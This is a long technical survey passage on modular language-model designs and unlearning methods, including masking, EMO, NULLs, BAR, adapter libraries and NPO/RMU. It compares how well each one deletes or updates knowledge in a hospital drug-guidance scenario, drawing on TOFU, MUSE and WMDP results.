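After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. GRAM is similar but adds separate modules and lets some labelled text update the core.

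Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, and then removed its biology knowledge. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. It needed about 5% more computation to match an ordinary model's general performance. It took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method after training took 50.

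Masking probably beat the filters because many articles outside biology contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues found direct evidence that reserved weights absorb unlabelled text on their topic, as Roland and colleagues suspect GRAM's modules do. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the topic to remove, unlabelled Spanish text produced much stronger updates in the reserved weights than English text did. After training with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the general weights held about as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But articles about two drugs would be much harder to tell apart than Spanish and English, which share few words.

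Masking can also damage the rest of the model. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried a simpler version in which repeated stories could update only reserved neurons. The general neurons learned less because the repeated stories didn't update them. They also came to rely on the reserved neurons, because the two groups made predictions together. Removing the reserved neurons therefore made the model worse at new stories too, and this effect grew during training. For a small linear network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that removing the reserved neuron doesn't recover the model that training without the memorised text would have produced.

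Shilov and colleagues' method should reduce this dependence, because it switches the reserved weights off for text labelled as something else. But in the Wikipedia experiment, only 10% of the non-biology text was labelled this way. The reserved weights stayed on for the rest, so biology could still influence the general weights, and the removal isn't exact.

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) applies masking to many groups of documents without topic labels. The method clusters the training data by meaning and divides the model's parameters into blocks. A small router assigns the main update from each cluster to one block, but every prediction uses all the blocks. To remove a document, the developer runs an existing post-hoc unlearning method only on that document's block. On TOFU and MUSE, two standard tests of unlearning, this preserved more of the model's usefulness than ordinary unlearning,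 while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk stayed about the same.

### EMO: groups that form without labels

The designs so far need a person or a clustering program to divide the data first. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) relies only on document boundaries. EMO is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. These blocks are also called experts, but nobody assigns them to domains. EMO has 128 experts in each layer, one of which is always active, and uses eight per token.

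In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router selects experts for each token separately, and experts tend to specialise in features such as prepositions or punctuation. EMO first averages the router's scores over a whole document to select a pool of experts, for example 32, and then routes every token in the document to experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts used together come to specialise in subjects such as health or politics.

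Wang and colleagues trained EMO on a trillion tokens, and it performed about as well overall as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. When they kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, compared with more than ten for the ordinary model.

EMO can answer health questions with a quarter of its experts, but that doesn't show it can forget the subject. Deletion requires the other three-quarters to be unable to answer those questions. Wang and colleagues suggest disabling experts to restrict what a model can do, but they didn't test it. The attention weights and the always-active expert could also hold health knowledge, because they learned from every document.

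EMO has more promise for updates. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put them back into the full model. The full model improved, though it didn't do as well as the 32 experts on their own. Fine-tuning may have made the experts work less well with the other 96, or the router may not always have selected them.

### NULLs: a random mask for each source

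Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, try to combine clean removal with shared learning. Their models, called NULLs, have two kinds of neurons in each feed-forward layer. *Shared neurons* are active for every document. *Sink neurons* form a large pool, and each source activates only a small random subset of it, called its mask. The source's name seeds a random-number generator, so the program can recreate the mask at any time.

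In the main experiment, each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles was a separate source. A model with a billion parameters had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sink neurons per layer, and each article activated 100 of the sink neurons. Two articles therefore share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sink neurons per layer. Each sink neuron is in the masks of about 75,000 articles, so an article can be identified only by its combination of neurons.

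No label tells the model which facts are specific to an article. The separation comes from how often other articles overwrite what each neuron has learned. Suppose only one article gives the year in which a certain drug was first made:

1. When the program trains on the article, both the shared neurons and the article's 100 sink neurons move toward predicting the year.
2. The program then trains on other articles. All of them change the shared neurons, which gradually lose the year. Each sink neuron is active for only one article in 80, so it keeps more of what it learned.
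3. When the article comes round again, its sink neurons already help to predict the year. The error is smaller, so the shared neurons receive less pressure to learn it.
4. After several rounds, the sink neurons hold the year, and whatever the shared neurons had learned of it fades.

If thousands of articles mention that aspirin is a painkiller, they keep reinforcing that fact in the shared neurons. The process depends on repetition, and the Wikipedia model was trained on the whole collection seven times, so a source that is used only once in training might not separate as well.

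To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues turned facts from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the probability of the right answer $a$ with that of plausible wrong answers $a_1', \dots, a_n'$:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{p(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i' \mid q)^{1/|a_i'|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, and the exponents correct for the answers' lengths. A truth ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They measured this ratio with the article's own mask and then with the mask of the most similar other article, which the model would use after a removal.

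The ratio hardly changed for facts found in several articles, but mostly fell close to zero for facts found in only one. Some of the single-article facts survived, but a model retrained without the article also got them right, presumably by inferring them from other text. NULLs closely matched the retrained model on all three groups of facts, which is the standard set out at the start for removing a publisher's documents. Two post-hoc unlearning methods did not meet this standard because they damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target.

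NULLs also matched an ordinary model of the same size on four general tests, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%. But the recall results with an article's own mask assume that the right article is already known. In practice, the model would have to find the closest article by comparing embeddings, and it would activate only one, even for a question about a drug interaction described in two articles.

### The Harry Potter test

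Ghosal and colleagues also tested removing a larger source. They trained a billion-parameter model on web text and all seven Harry Potter books. They divided the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more source. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on the web text alone.

With the books' mask off, the model was no better than the model never trained on the books at predicting their text or answering questions about them. Prompts optimised to make the model recite the books also worked no better on it than on the model never trained on them.

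The next test fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured how well they predicted another part. An ordinary model recovered its knowledge of the books within 10 steps after post-hoc unlearning. NULLs with the mask off learned at about the same rate as the model trained without the books, so the active weights seem to have kept little that could speed up relearning.

However, the attacker in this test leaves the mask off. Someone who has the model's file and knows how it generates masks could use one to restore the model's knowledge of the books.

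### Permanent deletion uses up the pool

To prevent that, the developer could set a removed source's sink neurons to zero. Ghosal and colleagues propose this, but all their removal tests withheld the mask instead. Zeroing also damages other sources, because they use the same neurons. Each deletion removes 100 of the 8,000, chosen at random, so after $n$ deletions the expected share of the pool that remains is

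$$\left(1-\frac{100}{8{,}000}\right)^n = 0.9875^n$$

| Articles deleted | Sink neurons left | Left per remaining article, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 88 |
| 55 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 28% | 28 |
| 200 | 8% | 8 |

Deleting about 55 articles, fewer than one in 100,000, removes half the pool of sink neurons and could severely damage the model's knowledge of the other articles. In a smaller experiment, models trained with only 50 sink neurons per article had an average truth ratio of about 1, which means they gave right answers barely more probability than wrong ones. Losing 50 of an article's 100 neurons after training may be worse, since the model never learned to work without them.

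A larger pool would help, but only in proportion to its size. Each layer would need a pool of about 8.7 million neurons to keep half the neurons after deleting 60,000 articles, or 1% of the total.

The developer can withhold any number of masks without affecting other sources, but the weights stay in place, like those of an unused adapter left on disk. That may not satisfy a court that treats the weights themselves as a copy. Permanent deletion is more practical with a few large sources. If the hospital had ten publishers and deleted two, the other eight would lose about 2.5% of their sink neurons. The shared neurons would still have been trained on the deleted articles, so the result would only approximate retraining without them.

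### How these designs compare with adapters

The table compares the designs on what a developer would need to use them.

| Design | Trained on all sources together | What the developer removes | Needed before training | Use with an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter library | Nothing after the base model | One adapter | A grouping, which can change later | Yes |
| DEMix | Attention and embeddings | One full-sized expert | A domain label for every document | No |
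| FlexOlmo | Nothing after the public model | One full-sized expert | Separate datasets | Yes |
| Masking (Shilov and colleagues) | General weights, partly | Reserved neurons and heads | Labels for some documents | No |
| EMO | All weights | Groups of small experts (untested) | Document boundaries | Partly |
| NULLs | Shared neurons | One source's mask | A name for every source | No |

Adapters take the least storage, at less than 100 megabytes each for rank 16. FlexOlmo also works with an existing model. Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and its average score rose to 52.8, compared with 49.8 when they continued training the original with the same computation. But each answer then took 2.5 times as much computation. A full-sized expert makes sense for a publisher with billions of tokens, more than an ordinary adapter can hold.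 A later method, BAR, extends FlexOlmo's approach to post-training.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make an existing mixture-of-experts model modular by applying EMO's document rule only during the last 50 billion tokens of training. With a quarter of the experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO, which was trained with the rule from the start. So some of the structure can be added late in training, but the training run this requires is still far more than a hospital could afford.

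NULLs offer much finer control than adapters. Six million rank-16 adapters would take up nearly 600 terabytes, while masks take no storage. But the developer has to define the sources before pretraining, and Ghosal and colleagues say that handling requests that don't match them remains an open problem. If each article is a source, the developer can remove a publisher by withholding the masks for all its articles, but a fact repeated in several of them may be stored in the shared neurons. The developer can't remove a single article if the source is the whole publisher. With adapters, the hospital can regroup its documents and retrain the adapters.

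The hospital could benefit from NULLs only if its model's supplier had used them in pretraining. It could then ask the supplier to switch off a source that no adapter could have removed from the base model. The hospital would still need adapters for its own documents. Training those adapters, or any other post-training, might weaken the separation, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test this.

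## Can one topic be updated without disturbing the others?

The hospital may need to add a topic, such as a newly approved group of drugs, or replace an outdated one, such as last year's drug guidance. Adding or replacing an adapter doesn't change the weights of the others, which is why the first month's adapter in AdapterSwap's news test did not get worse. The hospital may also want to switch to a better base model when one comes out, which would affect every adapter at once.

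Adding an adapter can make answers on other topics worse even when the other adapters' weights stay the same, because the new adapter competes with them for questions. For example, an adapter for a new anticoagulant could be selected for questions about warfarin that the older adapter used to answer correctly. Average accuracy may not reveal this, so *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also measures the *negative flip rate*, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. Suppose the assistant answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After an update, it gets 45 of those 900 wrong but correctly answers 45 that it previously got wrong. Accuracy is still 90%, but the negative flip rate is 5%.

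### Replacing one part of a large model

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tested replacement on a large scale with a method called BAR. It uses full-sized experts, not LoRA adapters. They started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and added experts for maths, programming, tool use and safety, in four steps:

1. For each domain, the developer puts a new expert beside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward parts, called the anchor, and trains this pair separately from the other domains. The maths and code experts get up to 50 billion tokens of further pretraining, known as mid-training. They then train on example answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts train only on example answers.
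2. The attention weights and other shared weights stay frozen during mid-training. Training on example answers also changes the embeddings and the output layer, and reinforcement learning changes all the shared weights. Without this freedom, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own domain instead of 46.4.
3. The developer puts the anchor and the four experts into one mixture-of-experts model and averages the shared weights that now differ.
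4. The developer freezes everything except the router and trains it on 5% of the example answers.

To replace an expert, the developer trains a new version and repeats the last two steps. Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, and a maths expert with one also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Expert replaced | Its domain, expert alone | Its domain, full model | Largest fall in any other domain |
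|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.7 → 50.4 | 33.4 → 49.9 | 0.5 |
| Maths | 41.9 → 55.8 | 43.2 → 56.2 | 0.5 |

The full model improved by 16.5 points on code and 13.0 on maths, and its scores in the other domains hardly changed. It performed about as well in each domain as the new expert did alone, whereas EMO's retrained experts lost some of their advantage when Wang and colleagues put them back into the model.

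Morrison and colleagues also compared BAR with other ways of adding the same four domains. The scores are averages over seven domains.

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| Retraining on all domains, without mid-training | 47.8 |
| Retraining on all domains, with mid-training | 50.5 |
| Further training of the initial model, one domain after another | 45.3 |
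| Averaging separate models, without mid-training | 36.9 |
| Averaging separate models, with mid-training | 6.5 |

Only full retraining did better than BAR, and it requires the original pretrained model and all the mid-training data. Averaging whole models after mid-training produced a model that barely worked, probably because training had moved their weights too far apart.

### What happened to the model's older abilities

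Morrison and colleagues state that BAR updates experts without degrading existing domains, but their results for adding the experts one at a time only partly support this.

| Experts | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Maths added | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 69.5 |
| Code added | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 72.4 |
| Tool use added | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 74.9 |
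| Safety added | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

The chat score fell by 10.2 points. The model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 77.8 to 66.0, and its score on a test of open-ended conversation fell from 20.0 to 11.4.

Morrison and colleagues don't explain the drop, but their other results narrow down the causes. Combining the experts can't be the main cause, because pairing each expert with only the anchor lowered the chat score to between 38.1 and 42.5. The two models retrained on all domains also scored lower, at 43.9 and 43.2, so about half of the loss came with the new training data whichever method they used. The initial model's training had ended with reinforcement learning on following precise instructions. The new experts started from an earlier version of the model and never went through that stage, which may explain some of the loss.

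The stable maths average also hides a decline on harder problems. As the other three experts were added, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 40.0 to 31.6, while the score on GSM8K's easier school problems rose from 75.8 to 80.8.

An adapter library avoids one possible source of this interference, because its adapters have no shared weights to average. If the router loads no adapter for an ordinary conversation, the hospital gets the base model's chat ability unchanged. BAR's averaging also complicates deletion, since a removed expert's data still influences the shared weights until the developer averages them again without that expert.

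BAR's tests mostly measured skills, and none of the experts was meant to add factual knowledge. The general knowledge score was 28.5 in the initial model and 28.4 at the end. The replacements therefore show that a developer can upgrade one skill with little effect on the others. They don't show that a new fact, such as a drug's revised maximum dose, will replace the old one.

### What separate updates cost

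Suppose a library has $k$ topics of equal size, and training on one topic costs one unit. If each topic changes once, at a different time, the hospital retrains one adapter per change and pays $k$ units in all. With a single model that it retrains on all topics after every change, each of the $k$ changes costs $k$ units:

$$C_{\text{separate}} = k, \qquad C_{\text{joint}} = k \times k = k^2$$

For 20 topics, that is 20 units compared with 400. Adding 20 topics one at a time to a single model takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ units, because each retraining also covers the earlier topics. Morrison and colleagues make the same argument for BAR, although each of its experts takes somewhat more compute to train than an ordinary model because the anchor runs beside it.

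The advantage depends on changes arriving separately. If the hospital made all 20 changes together once a year, retraining the single model would take 20 units, the same as retraining 20 adapters.

BAR's full-sized experts also increase the compute needed for every answer. BAR reaches its full score only when all five experts run for each token. With four, the overall score was 48.2, and with two it fell to 38.8. A LoRA library that loads one adapter per question doesn't have this problem.

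### When the library is full

A library that gains an adapter for every new batch of documents keeps growing, and similar adapters become harder for the router to tell apart. Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026), in *CaLLM*, set a limit on the number of adapters. CaLLM averages the base model's activations over each new batch of training data and compares the result with a stored embedding for each adapter, called its prototype. It then does one of three things:

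- *Reuse.* If the nearest prototype is close enough, CaLLM trains that adapter further on the new batch and moves its prototype halfway toward the batch's embedding.
- *Create.* If no prototype is close and there is room, it starts a new adapter.
- *Repurpose.* If no prototype is close and the library is full, it trains the least-used adapter on the new batch.

Celik and colleagues tested this on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using eight varied tasks introduced one after another. With room for eight adapters, each task got its own, and scores on earlier tasks barely fell. With six, two kinds of maths problem shared an adapter with little loss in performance. With four, several unrelated tasks shared one adapter, and scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two, they fell by 0.25.

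Shared adapters did better when small batches from all the tasks arrived in mixed order. Four adapters then averaged 0.42 and eight averaged 0.39, probably because each shared adapter kept receiving batches from its older tasks.

Repurposing adapters would be risky for the hospital. CaLLM counts how many batches it has used to train each adapter, not how many questions the adapter has answered. The hospital trains its drug guidance adapter only a few times a year, so CaLLM could overwrite it even if pharmacists used it every day.

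Repurposing an adapter is also a poor way to delete a topic. *Route, Reuse, Repurpose*, an abstract about CaLLM for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes repurposing as "intentional knowledge removal", but CaLLM chooses the adapter by how little it has been used, not by whether its documents have been withdrawn. The published pseudocode also starts the new training from the adapter's old weights without resetting them, so the old documents still influence the result.

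### Do later topics need their own adapters?

Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, tested whether earlier adapters can make later ones unnecessary. Their method, LiteLoRA, keeps all the earlier adapters active while it trains a new one. It then freezes the new adapter and trains a single on-off switch for it, with a penalty for leaving the adapter on. If the switch ends up off, LiteLoRA discards the adapter.

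The LiteLoRA experiments used image classifiers, and the number of adapters kept depended on the order of the tasks. LiteLoRA kept 5 to 8 of 10 adapters on one image set, 6 to 14 of 20 on another, and 6 or 7 of 20 on a third. Its accuracy was slightly higher than that of the method it builds on, which keeps every adapter.

A library of facts probably has less redundancy than a set of adapters for classifying images. Images of different objects share edges, textures and shapes, so an adapter trained on some objects can help recognise others. LiteLoRA also kept the classifier's output layer, which learned each new set of categories, even when it discarded the adapter. By contrast, an adapter trained before the new guidance came out can't contain the new doses. Dieudonné and colleagues also warn that a later task may need features that only a discarded adapter had.

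Deleting a topic cleanly takes more retraining when topics share adapters. If 20 topics share six adapters equally, removing one topic means retraining its adapter on 2.3 other topics, on average. With CaLLM, the hospital would also have to recompute the adapter's prototype, which is partly an average of the withdrawn documents' embeddings.

Stacking adapters as LiteLoRA does is even worse. Each adapter is trained while the earlier ones are active, so its weights depend on their training data too. To remove a topic exactly, the developer would have to retrain every adapter that came after it, which averages 9.5 adapters in a stack of 20 with one adapter per topic. Adapters take up little storage, so the hospital is better off keeping some redundant ones than giving up easy deletion.

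### When the base model holds the old fact

If the hospital replaces the drug guidance adapter, last year's doses may remain in other parts of the system. The base model may have learned them in pretraining, and another adapter may have learned them from an article that quotes last year's guidance. The hospital can search its articles for outdated doses, but the new adapter has to override any that the base model learned.

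An experiment in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) shows how incomplete an update can be. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on altered versions of facts and then asked it about each fact in several ways. The table covers the facts the model knew before this training.

| Answers after training | Share of known facts |
|---|---|
| New answer only | 29.1% |
| Both old and new answers | 37.2% |
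| Old answer only | 12.2% |
| Neither | 21.4% |

The model gave the new answer at least some of the time for 66.3% of these facts, compared with 55.6% of the facts it hadn't known, so knowing the old answer didn't stop it from learning the new one. But the model often kept the old answer too. A larger adapter may do better, since Back and colleagues found that recall of CounterFact's false statements improved with rank.

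The earlier example of a rank-1 adapter suggests why a model might give the new dose for some wordings of a question and the old dose for others. The base model favoured the old dose with a strength of 0.7, and the adapter favoured the new one with a strength of 1 when the question's activation lay exactly along the adapter's key. A differently worded question might overlap with the key by only 0.6, which reduces the adapter's strength to 0.6, so the model gives the old dose. Training on many wordings should help, because the adapter learns to respond to all of them.

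The hospital should test the model with more than direct questions about each changed dose. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also uses questions that require the model to act on a new fact, combine it with other facts it has learned, or accept it when it contradicts something learned earlier. If the new maximum is 40 milligrams a day, the hospital could ask whether 60 milligrams a day is safe, or how many 20-milligram tablets a patient may take each day.

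Even if only a few doses change, it is safer to train a new adapter on the complete new edition than to train the existing adapter further on those doses. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) describes the trade-off that further training creates between learning the new facts and keeping those already in the adapter. Pletenev and colleagues also found that training on only a few facts can damage many others.

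### Changing the base model

An adapter depends on its base model because it responds to that model's activations. Suppose a warfarin adapter has the key $k = (1, 0)$. In the old base model, questions about warfarin produce the activation $(1, 0)$ and questions about ibuprofen produce $(0, 1)$, so only warfarin questions activate the adapter. In the new base model, warfarin questions produce $(0.6, 0.8)$ and ibuprofen questions produce $(0.8, -0.6)$. The adapter now responds to warfarin questions with a strength of 0.6 and to ibuprofen questions with a strength of 0.8, so it adds the warfarin dose more strongly to answers about ibuprofen than to answers about warfarin.

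An adapter can become less accurate when moved to a new version of its base model, even if it loads without an error. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict how 19 users would tag films, then moved them from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The layers may also change between model generations. Qwen3.5 has fewer layers than Qwen3 and uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of them, so Qwen3 adapters don't fit it.

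*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) further pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of text in turn and tested an old adapter after each one. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original model, but better than no adapter. That may be acceptable for a general skill, but a drug guidance adapter that works only partly could lead the model to give wrong doses.

A developer can try to translate the adapter. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to a related model that also accepts images. They ran the same 461 text sequences through both models and found the matrix $M$ that best converts the new model's activations into the old model's:

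$$\min_M \sum_i \|M h_i^{\text{new}} - h_i^{\text{old}}\|^2 + \lambda \|M\|_F^2, \qquad A' = AM$$

The second term, with a small constant $\lambda$, keeps the numbers in $M$ from growing too large. The translated adapter uses $A'$ in place of $A$. In the warfarin example, this changes the key to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives a strength of 1 for warfarin and 0 for ibuprofen. One set of these matrices works for every adapter moved between the same two models. But GRAFT leaves $B$ unchanged, so an adapter's output may still suit the old model better than the new one.

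Dinh and colleagues use the translated adapter only as a starting point and then train it on data for a new task. On ten text tasks, accuracy averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% when training started from random numbers. Some of this small gain may have arisen because the translated adapters varied in rank and in which matrices they covered. The experiment doesn't show that translation preserves facts. Starting from an old adapter would also break the exact guarantee if that adapter had learned from documents that a publisher has since withdrawn.

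Other methods try to avoid retraining. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of the two models' weights and needs no training data. *LoRA-X* (2025) makes adapters easier to move by letting them only strengthen or weaken features that the base model already has. The paper demonstrates this on image generators, where the restriction suits a change of style, but it could hinder an adapter that has to store new doses.

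Chen and colleagues instead have the old base model and its adapter answer a set of stored questions, then train an adapter for the new base model to reproduce the probabilities of those answers. This kept film-tagging accuracy at its old level across three changes of model generation, within 1.7 points of retraining on the users' own tags. The process took 38 minutes on a phone with a 4-billion-parameter model. The method makes sense when the original training data is gone. But for the drug guidance, it would copy the old adapter's mistakes and could pass on knowledge from withdrawn articles.

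The hospital still has its documents, so the safest choice is to retrain every adapter on them. Xu and colleagues estimate that training one adapter on a moderately sized dataset takes about four hours on one graphics processor, or 8,000 hours for a company with 2,000 such adapters. At that rate, a hospital with 30 adapters would need about 120 hours and would then have to retest them all. BAR has the same limitation, because changing its anchor means retraining every expert.

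The hospital should also choose a base model it can keep running for as long as it needs. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers had to train a separate adapter for each version of the company's on-device model, and the last training toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems. A reply in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* says that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27.

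## How does deleting an adapter compare with unlearning after training?

The main advantage of unlearning after training is that developers can apply it to a model that wasn't designed to be modular. They need only the trained weights, text covering what the model should forget and, usually, text covering what it should keep. The hospital could therefore use it to try to remove what its base model learned about a withdrawn drug in pretraining, which deleting an adapter can't remove. But much of the knowledge often remains when the model is tested.

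### Gradient ascent

The simplest method runs training in reverse. Ordinary training reduces the model's error on a text, while gradient ascent increases its error on the forget set $F$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. This loss has no lower limit. When the probability of the withdrawn dose has fallen to one in a million, reducing it to one in a billion still lowers the loss, and the updates don't get smaller.

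Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". The model moves steadily away from its original state until it writes gibberish, and its performance on other subjects falls to almost nothing. Stopping early can prevent this, but they found that the right time to stop varies from case to case with no clear pattern.

### Negative preference optimisation

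Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which here are the ones to forget:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

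The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero, so there is less and less to gain from pushing an answer's probability down further. Its gradient for each example is the gradient from ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets the answer. The table shows this for $\beta = 0.1$.

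| Answer's probability, relative to the original model | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1 | 0.48 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 1 | 0.02 |

These ratios look extreme because they apply to whole answers. For a 20-token answer, the ratio is $10^{-10}$ when each token's probability falls to about a third of what it was.

For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. But *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO's gentler updates do.

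Developers usually combine either method with ordinary training on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues found that this extra training improved forgetting as well as general performance, up to a point. They suggest that the extra training preserves the form of the answers while NPO changes the facts in them. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers, much as a retrained model would. The hospital might not want this, since its pharmacists are safer with a refusal.

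A later version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides each answer's log probability by its length, which makes forgetting more even across easy and hard examples. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes SimNPO as the best current gradient-based method.

### Scrambling internal representations

Other methods change the activations inside the model instead of the probabilities of its answers. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains the model to replace its activations on the forget set with a meaningless random vector. In simplified form, it minimises

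$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's activation there, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term scrambles the activations that later layers receive for text about the unwanted topic, and the second keeps the activations for retained text as they were. Later layers may therefore still hold facts about the topic that the scrambled activations no longer retrieve.

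Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on Zephyr-7B in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Random guessing gets about 25% on both WMDP and MMLU, the test of broad knowledge.

| Method | WMDP (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5% | 60.8% |
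| Gradient ascent | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| NPO | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| RMU | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' adapter | 35.4% | 48.7% |

Gradient ascent removed the dangerous knowledge along with everything else MMLU measures. The other methods left much of the dangerous knowledge in place and still lowered the model's MMLU score by at least 12 points. RMU did less damage to Yi-34B, a larger model, lowering its MMLU score only from 72.6% to 70.6%. But after RMU, Yi-34B still answered 51.2% of the biology questions correctly.

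### TOFU: a test with invented authors

WMDP can't show how close a method comes to retraining, because nobody has retrained these models without the dangerous texts. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison possible by using 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. The tester fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then uses an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. No pretraining text mentions these people, so fine-tuning a second model on only the remaining authors gives the correct result with little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto standard for testing unlearning in language models.

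TOFU's main measure, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. A value near zero means that the outputs are easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. *Model utility* combines scores on real authors, facts about the world and the remaining invented authors.

Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they first tried unlearned effectively. Zhang and colleagues then reported that only NPO with retain-set training both passed 0.05 when forgetting 10% of the authors and largely preserved utility. With a heavier weight on the retain set, it passed even when forgetting 90% of them.

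These successes are fragile. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, NPO's forget quality for 5% of the authors was about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ on Llama-2-7B, hardly better than the $3 \times 10^{-16}$ before unlearning. The two groups used different training settings, and in their main comparison Zhang and colleagues evaluated each method at the point in training where its forget quality was highest. A hospital couldn't find that point without the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

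### MUSE: what owners and operators need

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their forget sets contain up to 3.3 million tokens, 22 times as many as TOFU's. They set six requirements, and the first three protect the owner of the data:

- The model can't reproduce the text word for word.
- It can't answer questions about the text's content.
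- Nobody can tell that it was ever trained on the text.
- It keeps its performance on the retain set.
- The method works for large forget sets.
- The method keeps working when requests arrive one after another.

The third requirement rules out forgetting too much as well as too little. A model that has never read an article finds it about as predictable as any similar article. After aggressive unlearning, the model may find the article far less predictable than that, which marks it as one that somebody tried to remove. To measure this, Lee and colleagues use a statistical test that tries to separate the forget set from similar text the model has never seen. Its accuracy is expressed as an AUC, where 0.5 means that the test does no better than chance. They compare the unlearned model with a retrained one:

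$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5 and the unlearned one has 0.9, the leak is 0.8. A perfect method scores zero, and a large positive or negative value means that someone could detect the removal from the model.

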